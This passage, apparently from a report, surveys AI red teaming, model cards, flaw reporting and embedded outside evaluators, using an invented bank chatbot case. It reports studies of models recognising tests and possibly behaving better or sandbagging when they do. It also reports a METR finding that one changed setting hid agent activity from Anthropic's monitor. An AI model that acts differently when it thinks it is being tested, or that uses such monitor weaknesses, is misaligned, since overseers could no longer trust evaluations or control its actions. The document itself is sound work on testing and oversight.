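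The test requests also need checking, because some may not be harmful. The 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten concerned political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of these would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two clearly would not. If a test set includes harmless requests, a model's attack success rate rises when it answers them helpfully.

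These objections don't apply to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure. A tester who has obtained a customer's balance doesn't need a success rate to show that the bank has a problem.

### Is it "security theater"?

Even a sound result is of little use if the developer ignores it. Feffer and Sinha based their warning about "security theater" on 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, which covered models including GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers often did not say what they had fixed or whether the fix had worked. Feffer and Sinha feared that red teaming could become a way to stamp products as approved. An internal team has a conflict of interest and so may never recommend blocking a release, while an outside team that would recommend it often has no power to enforce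 it.

Developers' public responses to the attacks in the research papers were mostly muted. Researchers who got ChatGPT to reveal training data told OpenAI 90 days before publishing their paper. OpenAI did change ChatGPT, but only after the paper came out.

One reply is that blocking a release is the wrong test of whether red teaming works, since a developer that finds a fault, repairs it and then releases the model has used red teaming properly. Feffer and Sinha also acknowledge that all six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their evidence came from what companies had published, and they accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote their account of Microsoft's work partly in answer to this kind of scepticism, and it describes a serious fault that engineers then repaired.

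The evidence shows that outsiders often can't tell a useful red-teaming exercise from one done for appearances, but it doesn't show that red teaming is useless. A company that announces only that it has red-teamed its model deserves the criticism, and could easily answer it by publishing what it fixed and the retest results.

### Harms that no transcript shows

Researchers at Data & Society, a research institute, are more concerned about what red teamers never look for. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) argue that red teaming works when everyone can agree that something is a flaw, such as a model revealing a credit card number. They say it works badly for contested ideas such as fairness and can't deal with harms that depend on how people use a system. At the DEF CON exercise, which the researchers attended, the organisers set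 all 21 challenges in advance, leaving no room for failures that nobody had foreseen.

In later work, Singh and colleagues add that public events let people judge finished systems but give them no say in how companies design those systems. Tech Policy Press' *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability* lists civil rights and workers' jobs among the things red teaming won't protect. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also criticises current efforts for focusing on technical flaws in models.

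Testers can partly answer this objection by writing precise tests for some social harms. To check for discrimination, the bank can send its chatbot the same loan question under names typical of different ethnic groups and compare the answers. People may still disagree about whether a difference is unfair, but they will be working from the same figures.

Other harms never appear in a transcript. If the bank closes its telephone line once the chatbot is running, some elderly customers may struggle to reach their money even if every answer the chatbot gives is correct. The bank therefore needs to consider this harm in its risk assessment. Friedler and colleagues want organisations to keep red teaming but combine it with impact assessments, outside audits and public consultation, and to set aside staff and money beforehand to fix what it finds. They object to using it as a seal of approval, and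 the rule of three is another good reason not to.

### Models that notice the test

The calculations so far assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does with customers, and that assumption is becoming less safe. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, or misbehave because it expects no real consequences. Running more trials doesn't solve this. If a model refuses every harmful request when it recognises a test, a million clean trials under those conditions give the bank no information about how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

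Models can recognise many tests if someone asks them to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of 413 tests from records of 333 real conversations and coding sessions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues regard these scores as an upper limit, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise.

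Traditional tests are especially easy to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour. The model labelled at least 98.9% of runs from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Many tests contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

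To avoid such clues, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and used the replies to predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. When the frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before, were correct 54% of the time, little better than chance. A red team's collection of successful attacks is selected in a similar way, so a fall in the attack success rate may be a poor guide to whether customers will see fewer failures.

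Simulated conversations can't replace red teaming. Williams and colleagues predicted that one kind of misbehaviour would occur 1.7 times in 100,000 replies, but it occurred 35.2 times. Simulations can also miss rare harms. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. A red team can search for that failure deliberately, as an attacker may.

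It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because a blatant hazard could make a task both easier to recognise as a test and easier to refuse. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one run, the model poured after reasoning that refusing might be the correct answer but that it was probably expected to pour.

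Other studies also conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of test awareness the researchers measured. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Refusing seems too strict as a general rule, given the mixed evidence. Li and colleagues suggest a more practical policy of measuring how recognisable a test is and reporting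 this alongside the result.

### The minimum a report must state

Kaur reviewed nine public documents on frontier models and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of failures and trials. Feffer and Sinha ask for at least four things: the resources spent, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and what other tests it ran. Readers need more than that to rely on a number, so the table adds the main requirements of Kaur, Chouldechova and colleagues, and Li and colleagues to the list.

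| What the report must state | What the reader needs it for |
|---|---|
| System version, threat model and goals tested | Deciding whether the result applies to the reader's own use |
| What counts as one trial, the number of trials and the number of failures | Calculating the failure rate or its upper bound |
| How many prompts came from the same template | Correcting the bound for related trials |
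| Number of attempts allowed per goal | Comparing the rate with another one |
| Definition of success, and the judge's errors on each system | Correcting the measured rate |
| How often the same procedure breaks systems known to be unsafe, and safe ones | Deciding how much a clean result is worth |
| How easily the system could recognise the test | Judging whether the result will hold in real use |
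| Time, money and expertise spent | Judging how determined an attacker the test represents |
| Success against goals set beforehand, other tests run, repairs, retests and known gaps | Deciding what still needs testing |

The bank's report might then state that testers made 520 separate attempts, each lasting up to an hour, to obtain another customer's balance from a named version of the chatbot, and that none succeeded. At 95% confidence, attempts of this kind succeed less than 0.57% of the time. The report might also state that the same procedure had broken an unprotected version in nine out of ten attempts, and that nobody had tested for bad pension advice.

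## How outsiders check developers' claims

When a developer publishes a test result, readers usually have to trust its account of the test. According to Brundage and colleagues, public documents rarely show the exact conditions of a test, whether the result holds in other settings, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad finding. Developers can leave all of this out without lying. Their staff also decide when to stop testing, and people who want to release a model will probably question a bad result more closely than a good one.

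Publishing everything wouldn't solve the problem, because some details would help attackers or competitors and few readers could interpret the rest. Financial auditors avoid these difficulties by examining a company's confidential records and publishing only their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want similar audits for frontier models, which in their view get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

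### What an outsider needs

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish access to the model, information about it and time to test it. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including the ability to retrain the model. An evaluator who gets only the public product may reach its usage limits before collecting enough trials. If the product refuses to help with a weapon, the evaluator also can't tell whether the model has the knowledge to help. Developers can settle that by providing a version without refusals or filters.

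Information from the developer helps evaluators decide what to test. For example, they may notice from the developer's own results that nobody tried a certain kind of attack. More time lets them design new tests and repeat ones that went wrong, but AISI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in capabilities might call for white-box access and comprehensive information.

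Evaluators also need expertise and independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that they shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. They need freedom to publish too, because customers won't learn about a fault if the evaluator may report it only to the developer.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the first level, which they considered the best of current practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly vouch for a particular system. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

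### Testing a model card at DEF CON

An outsider also needs a definite claim to test, and a model card can supply one. In August 2024, the organisers of another public red-teaming event at DEF CON built the exercise around the model card for OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) reports that the organisers jokingly told a packed room that it would find no flaws in the model.

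The organisers had deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious. According to the card, OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, and a companion program, WildGuard, filtered out harmful ones, with benchmark scores as evidence. Participants looked for behaviour that contradicted the card, then wrote a "flaw report" arguing their case from the data. Software logged every prompt and answer, so nobody could hide failed attempts. A panel judged whether each report was important, well supported and inconsistent with the card. It paid bounties for successful reports and could change the card in response. Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports, and the panel paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

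The panel wanted evidence of a pattern, because any language model fails some of the time. Suppose a developer claims in a model card that a filter stops at least 95% of harmful requests of every kind. One request that gets through is consistent with that claim. But if a tester sends 60 unrelated requests of one kind and 12 get through, the claim is almost certainly false for that kind. A filter with a 5% failure rate would let through about three on average, and 12 or more in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests.

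Few participants had assembled this sort of evidence before. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because they gave only one example of a known kind of failure. To keep people interested, it offered $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for systematic flaws. Participants then submitted many jailbreaks, which they could mass-produce, and the panel stopped paying for single ones at the end of the first day. One security engineer found this frustrating but persisted and learned to demonstrate general failures. He earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid.

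The organisers had only three months to prepare. They had to combine four existing pieces of software, none of which let participants label answers as safe or unsafe. They also connected WildGuard to OLMo in a more permissive way than the panel expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier. Participants couldn't see this arrangement, but many of their reports reflected it. An assessor who had tested the two programs separately would have missed it.

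A policy researcher found a different kind of flaw in the model card, which could be read as saying that OLMo was suitable for legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes invented its answers. Another document had already ruled out this use, but participants hadn't seen it. The panel added the exclusion to the card. This corrected the claim but didn't change the model, so it helps a careful deployer but not someone who asks OLMo about a tenancy dispute without reading the card. McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers could instead list the permitted uses and forbid all others, though they expect the best solution to combine the two approaches.

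The panel's members came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, so the developer was helping to judge complaints about its own model. Volunteers helped participants argue their side. This arrangement seems adequate for a friendly trial with small prizes, but a company with sales at stake would have more reason to reject a good report. An independent chair would make the panel's decisions easier to trust.

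### Reporting flaws after release

Most flaws turn up outside organised events. Software companies have a routine for handling reports of flaws, which took decades to develop. A researcher who finds a security hole tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the hole, and then publishes. Coordinating bodies such as CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University, can help a report reach everyone affected. AI developers have borrowed parts of this routine, but it isn't fully suited to AI flaws.

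| | Software vulnerability | AI flaw |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | A weakness that an attacker could exploit | Behaviour that breaks a stated or implied policy, with or without an attacker |
| Usual evidence | One attack that works | A pattern over many trials |
| Who else may be affected | Other users of the same code | Users of several developers' models |
| Where to report it | Established coordinators and databases | Many separate channels with different rules |

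A programme that accepts only reports of security vulnerabilities might turn away a report that a chatbot invented court cases, because nobody attacked the chatbot. Lawyers have cited such invented cases in court papers.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know that some of the channels existed. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms had 7 to 53 fields. Most asked for the model's name but not separately for its version or how the user had accessed it, which developers need to know to fix a fault. A researcher whose attack worked on several companies' models had to fill in a different form for each company.

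FLARE-AI is the researchers' own free reporting tool, designed with help from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It has six required questions and shows more depending on the answers. It can send the finished report to several developers and coordinators at once, but it can't oblige them to act on it. It also gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, which only one of the 12 existing systems did. Possessing such material can be a crime regardless of intent, so a tester who saves an image as evidence may be breaking the law.

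Researchers also need legal protection. Developers' terms of use often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, which is what red teamers do, so testers may risk losing their accounts or being sued. Proposals in 2025, some from the FLARE-AI team, combined standard flaw reports with protection for people who test in good faith, known as a safe harbour. McGregor and colleagues want the safe harbour to apply even where a developer has no reporting programme. Brundage and colleagues would limit it to those who follow established good practice. That condition seems necessary, since any attacker can claim to be a researcher.

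### What developers disclose about outside testers

A system card may name the outside organisations that tested a model and summarise their findings. Readers learn much less about the terms of the testing, because the contracts are usually confidential. Without knowing the terms, readers can't tell whether an evaluator that found no serious problem had full access to the model for a month or only a chat interface for four days.

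Conditions for outside evaluators have improved in some ways. Charnock and colleagues noted in January 2026 that a few recent evaluators had received more time and could read models' written reasoning, though access remained inconsistent. OpenAI has published information about the confidentiality and publication terms for its outside testers. Evaluators have also begun to negotiate a right to describe the limits of their evaluations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. So far, these gains have gone mainly to a few well-known evaluators working with the largest developers.

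### Working inside the company

Testing a finished model can miss a lot, even when outsiders get generous access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model may do harm while the developer's own staff are using it, long before release. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't examine by sending prompts. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators therefore work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

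METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's agent monitoring in March 2026 was the first such assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR's staff had relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews. This time a METR employee could test part of the live system, with help from Anthropic's staff. Changing a single setting, for example, disguised the source of an agent's activity, and the monitor then ignored it. METR called this weakness "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that access is valuable.

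METR (2026) concluded that none of the weaknesses it found severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had patched some of them by the time METR published this conclusion. Anthropic received the detailed 26-page report, and some METR staff received a redacted version. METR described a few of the findings publicly in a later report.

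A second assessment followed a security incident at OpenAI. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days on site investigating how the company's models had behaved. They could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly, as Charnock and colleagues explain in their paper on embedded assessments.

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Six METR evaluators started at Anthropic in October, and the company can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that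 it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state which ones depended on missing evidence.

METR's readers can't see the redacted evidence, just as a financial auditor's readers don't see the books. But the auditor's readers know which standards the auditor followed and can expect another competent auditor to reach a similar view. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so its readers depend more on one team's judgement.

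OpenAI started more cautiously. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees that the programme falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run it.

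### What developers have to lose

Developers' first concern about giving outside evaluators access is security, since an evaluator's stolen password could expose a model's weights or the details of its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site is safer than working remotely, because evaluators can use the company's computers in a locked room and send nothing over the internet. This addresses the risk of theft fairly well.

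Evaluators remember what they see, so METR's staff, who work with both Anthropic and OpenAI, could unintentionally carry know-how from one to the other. Developers can limit this risk by restricting what each evaluator sees and requiring a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be free to move straight to a rival, so a well-restricted evaluator could pose less risk than an employee.

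Legal exposure is harder to deal with. An evaluator's notes may become evidence in court, and an American court has ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest procedures for handling court demands, but admit that developers will largely have to accept the risk. While embedded assessments remain voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by refusing them, so one that agrees to an assessment could reasonably ask why its competitors shouldn't have to accept the risk too.

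Assessments also require money and staff time. At OpenAI, the evaluators had planned two days on site, and using AI to help analyse the records cost about $400,000. Charnock and colleagues compare such costs with those of an incident like the one in July, after which OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The comparison would be stronger with evidence that embedded evaluators would have prevented that incident. Longer tests of a finished model can delay its release, but evaluators who are already on site can reduce the delay by testing earlier versions while training continues.

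Qualified evaluators may be scarcer than funding. Few organisations can check developers' claims about their models, and while evaluators spend months inside one company, they can't test other companies' models.

### Keeping assessors independent

An evaluator who works beside a company's staff and needs their goodwill to continue may become reluctant to embarrass them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

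METR's disclosures count in its favour, since an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have opened its report by disclosing the redactions. But METR's position is still weak, because Anthropic can end the arrangement. Under the contract test that Groves and colleagues use, an embedded evaluator is a second party however honest its reports are.

Developers who choose and pay their auditors can also put pressure on them, because they can take the next contract to someone more lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that make it harder for developers to shop for leniency, and observe waiting periods when people move between developers and auditors. They also want a body to inspect the auditors, as one already does in American financial auditing, and urgent work on payment arrangements that make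 auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

Independence also matters little if the developer can ignore the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they have little influence on development decisions. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and would give developers a narrow right to redact secrets but not unfavorable findings. A named senior employee would have to respond, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. Those steps would make findings harder to conceal or ignore, but the company would still make the final decision unless a law removed that power. Illinois will require annual audits but will still let each developer hire its own auditor.

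## How organisations use the two practices, and how many do

Only a handful of companies have embedded evaluators or publish 200-page system cards. Most organisations that use AI bought it from a supplier, which may or may not provide a model card. These organisations can pay for red teaming, ask about it or ignore it.

### Who writes, reads and acts

How an organisation can use either practice depends on whether it trains large models, builds products on a model it bought, or uses off-the-shelf products.

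| | Developer of large models | Company building on a bought model | Company using off-the-shelf AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the card | Its research, safety and legal staff | The supplier for the model, the company for its own product | The vendor, if anyone |
| Who reads it | Customers, regulators, researchers and critics | Engineers and risk staff who choose the model | Perhaps whoever approves software purchases |
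| Who commissions red teaming | The developer | The company, for the finished product | The vendor |
| Who acts on the findings | Training and safeguards teams, and executives who decide on release | The product team, and whoever may stop the launch | The buyer, who can restrict the tool or drop it |

Normally only the developer can change the model. A company that builds on a bought model works on what surrounds it: the standing instructions, the filters, the data the product can reach and the point at which a person takes over. If its testers find that the model gives bad pension advice, the company can block the subject, report the fault or change supplier, but it can't retrain a model whose weights the supplier keeps private. The company also has to write its own description of the finished product, because its staff need one and the supplier can't provide it.

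An estate agent whose staff draft letters with an off-the-shelf assistant has no model of its own to document, and the terms of use may forbid attacking the assistant. The firm can still ask the vendor for a model card and a summary of its red-team results. It can also try the assistant on a few dozen real letters and decide what staff may use it for.

A large company may be in all three positions at once. A bank might train its own fraud detector, build a chatbot on a bought model and give its staff an off-the-shelf assistant. For *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) surveyed executives at 1,000 organisations with annual revenue of about $500 million or more, and let them report any combination of building models, reselling them and using other people's.

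In the same survey, 88% thought that the developers of the underlying models, not the organisations using them, were responsible for reducing the risks of generative AI. This is partly right, because the developer knows the model best. But the developer has never seen the bank's instructions or its customers' accounts, so it can't have tested the product the bank will release. If the bank leaves the testing to the developer, nobody tests the connection between the model and the accounts.

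### A bank's assistant from purchase to release

The following case is invented, and real banks will divide the work differently. A bank's head of customer service wants an assistant that answers questions about accounts and cards, and she becomes its owner. Two suppliers offer suitable models. Before the bank signs a contract, a data scientist reads both model cards with a colleague from the model risk team, which checks every model the bank relies on. techUK (2025) cites banks' long experience of managing model risk as one reason the sector's AI assurance is comparatively advanced.

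The readers prefer one supplier, but its usage policy prohibits individual financial advice, nearly all its published tests are in English, and none of them covers pensions. The bank can still consider the model for answering questions about accounts, but it needs to keep the assistant from giving advice, test it in Welsh, and find out how it responds when a customer mentions retirement.

The bank's engineers then write the standing instructions and connect the model to account records. The supplier's card no longer describes the whole product, which can now do things the supplier never tested. The owner's team writes a short document about the assistant itself, covering its purpose, the model version, the excluded subjects and when a member of staff takes over. Call-centre staff will need this document more than the supplier's card.

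Red teaming happens twice. A small team attacks an early version as soon as it can read dummy accounts, while the engineers can still change the design easily. A larger team tests the release version six weeks before launch. It tries 40 times to obtain a customer's balance by posing as that customer's carer, and succeeds twice. It also asks 60 ordinary questions about retirement, and nine of the replies include a recommendation.

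Before the test, the bank wrote down that it would stop the release for any disclosure of another customer's data, or for recommendations in more than 1% of conversations about savings. The head of customer service has already announced the launch and wants to go ahead and fix both faults later. But the chief risk officer, who does not report to her, makes the decision, and he stops the release.

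The engineers move the identity check out of the model, so that the assistant can't retrieve a balance until the customer has logged in, whatever a user tells it. They also route every question about retirement savings to a person. The testers then make 300 new attempts to trigger each fault and obtain no balance and no recommendation. This shows, with 95% confidence, that such attempts succeed less than 1% of the time. That satisfies the limit for recommendations but would be a poor guarantee for balances, so the risk officer relies mainly on the login check to protect those. The testers also confirm that the assistant still answers ordinary questions about savings accounts, and the risk officer approves the launch.

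The bank keeps a file on the decision. It contains the version of the supplier's card that the bank read, the bank's own document, the risk assessment, the limits and both red-team reports with their logs. It also contains records of the repairs and the retest, a list of the faults the bank chose to accept, and the signed approval. If a customer complains two years later, an ombudsman can see what the bank knew when it made the decision. The bank also records in the file which events reopen the decision, mainly a new model version from the supplier, and who is allowed to switch the assistant off.

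Many organisations haven't planned that last step. ISACA (2026), a professional association for fields such as audit and security, polled European professionals in those fields. Most could not say how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a crisis.

Testing sometimes delays a release. Applause's *The State of Digital Quality in Testing AI 2026* (2026) describes a credit card provider that wanted a chatbot to recommend restaurants. Applause's testers found that the chatbot often ignored the cuisine customers asked for or misunderstood words such as "romantic", and the provider postponed the launch. Applause sells this kind of testing, so it had a reason to publicise the case. The faults were harmless but made the product look bad, which probably made the decision to postpone easier.

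The invented bank may be least typical in letting one named person say no to a launch. In Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026), a survey of 300 security executives at large American companies, 56% said that several teams shared responsibility for AI security, and 20% said that the security team alone was responsible. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI averaged 2.6 on the consultancy's four-level maturity scale, compared with 1.8 for those without one. Naming an owner may not have caused the difference, since companies that take responsible AI seriously probably do many other things as well. But when several teams share responsibility, each can reasonably expect another to stop a bad launch.

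### What red teamers say about their work

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with it. They included contractors, university researchers and staff at technology companies. Eleven said red teaming started after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before public release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive changes and a late product, and several interviewees had met managers who didn't want to hear it.

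One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders, the "blue team", win to avoid trouble later. Another contractor's team got into a weather forecasting system and paused the sensors connected to it. The team had also made the system produce fake disaster reports, which managers at first thought might attract visitors on social media. When it became clear that the weakness lay in the system's basic design and that the defenders couldn't repair it, the managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

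Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance. They use "inertia" for settings where a red team finds little because it has stopped looking widely. Testers who work beside the developers learn how they trained the model, and one interviewee thought this made testers less creative and led them into the defenders' traps. At another organisation, a manager told testers to use their imaginations and skip published attacks, because the engineers would already have defended against them. The engineers may not have done so, and trying a published attack takes a few minutes.

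The researchers call the third problem "mediocracy", which means doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the chatbot repeat them. At a social media company, four people divided up a keyword list and discussed only the words on it. An engineer at an online retailer said her company would avoid being the least compliant in its industry but "aim to be the second least". She thought that the safest company would give its customers a worse product and that regulators would be unlikely to single out the second least compliant.

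Red teamers also tended to have little standing. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. In another case the whole team was four part-time interns, whose findings a manager could easily dismiss. Most companies offered no formal psychological support, although some testers spent hours labelling violent or pornographic material. The engineer at the online retailer said that managers had gradually moved the work on AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to leave.

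Few of the interviewees used any research on the people who would use the product. When Ren and colleagues asked who they were protecting, they gave vague answers, such as teenagers, people who believe things easily, or a shop's customers. Eleven red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available. One contractor used ChatGPT to rewrite a single piece of misinformation in many versions for his team to feed into the system under test.

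Ren and colleagues recruited a small, unusual sample through social media and then through the first participants' contacts. The average age was 26, more than half had less than a year's experience in red teaming, and only two were women. The researchers heard little from the managers and defenders who come off badly in these accounts, and the keyword lists may reflect Chinese rules on content. The interviews therefore can't show how common such treatment is, in China or elsewhere. The pressure behind it is ordinary, though, because anyone with a finished product and a launch date has a reason to resent the person who finds the flaw.

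The researchers recommend red teaming throughout development, which is why the invented bank tested an early version. Early testing should reduce resistance, because changes are easier to make while the design is still open. It won't help much against a company that only wants to satisfy the regulator, since such a company can go through its keyword list at any stage. Solving that problem requires a regulator who asks for more, or a manager with the authority to do so.

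Inexperience is easier to address. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment by Dominique and colleagues in which prompt templates, which are ready-made patterns for attacks, helped outsiders without red-teaming expertise do better. Templates can also help engineers write documentation, but the sections on limitations still tend to be among the weakest, whether developers fill in Hugging Face's template themselves or a language model drafts the model card. An engineer can see from a template or prompt that a section is needed, but can't fill it in unless someone has run the test and the engineer has time to write up the result.

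### How many business leaders know the terms

The UK government commissioned a survey that asked about both practices by name. The consultancy DG Cities ran it with the pollster YouGov, and *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024) reports the results. An online questionnaire went to 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries. The researchers also interviewed 30 leaders who were developing or deploying AI in recruitment, finance, and connected and automated vehicles. The number of respondents familiar with each technique varied widely.

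| Technique | Share of respondents familiar with it |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 98% |
| Performance testing | 94% |
| Compliance audit | 94% |
| Bias audit | 62% |
| Conformity assessment | 61% |
| Model cards | 37% |
| Red teaming | 35% |

These figures measure familiarity, which is much weaker than use. A manager who has only read an article about red teaming can truthfully claim to be familiar with it, as can one whose company does it every week. Similarly, the 98% for risk assessment doesn't mean that nearly all managers could assess the risks of an AI system, because almost every manager has come across risk assessments in other settings, such as fire safety or construction. Some of the gap between 98% and 35% therefore comes from the wording, since "risk assessment" has an everyday meaning and "model card" means nothing to someone who hasn't come across it.

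Familiarity with a term also doesn't always match experience with the activity. A bank's risk manager may have read model documentation for years without hearing it called a model card, which would make the figure for model cards understate experience. A security manager may know red teaming from attacks on the company's network but never have considered it for a chatbot, which would make the figure for red teaming overstate experience with AI red teaming.

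It is less clear whom the respondents represent. The published summary doesn't list the seven industries or explain how the researchers chose people within them. It describes the sample as business leaders and managers, but LOTI's *AI in public services*, an article about the same research for London's councils, mentions leaders from business and the public sector. DG Cities also advertised for participants in *How are UK banks defining AI assurance?*, which invited professionals working on AI in banking and finance. The advertisement may have been only for the interviews. If many such volunteers also answered the questionnaire, the true figures for British business are probably lower, because these volunteers probably knew more about AI than the average manager.

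In a random sample of 1,347 people, a figure such as 35% would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The difference between model cards and red teaming is therefore too small to interpret, while the 24-point drop from conformity assessment to model cards is far too large to be due to chance. An unrepresentative sample could shift all the figures but would be less likely to change their order.

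The answers are also more than two years old. *Assuring AI*, the DG Cities web page that introduced the study, gave eight examples of assurance techniques, which did not include model cards or red teaming. Developers, governments and newspapers have since written a great deal about both, so more managers have probably heard of them now. DSIT's November 2024 report repeats the figures from the same 1,347 people, so it does not independently confirm them.

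Someone senior has to approve the money and the delay that red teaming involves, so it helps if leaders know what it is, though they don't need to know how to do it. A manager who is familiar with red teaming will probably be more receptive to a request for six weeks of it.

### How many organisations do the work

Surveys of use are newer and mostly smaller, and most come from companies that sell related products or services. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) covers 113 chief information security officers. Of their organisations, 16% used red teaming and adversarial testing designed for AI. About 71% had not yet done any adversarial testing of their AI systems, and 37% said it wasn't currently a priority. A separate policy on how staff may use AI was about four times as common as AI-specific red teaming and adversarial testing, at 66%.

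The 16% is about 18 organisations. Even if IANS had picked its respondents at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 9% to 23%. If 71% had done no testing, up to 29% had done some, nearly twice the 16% that listed it as a control in use. Some organisations have probably tried it once, perhaps before an important launch, but don't do it regularly.

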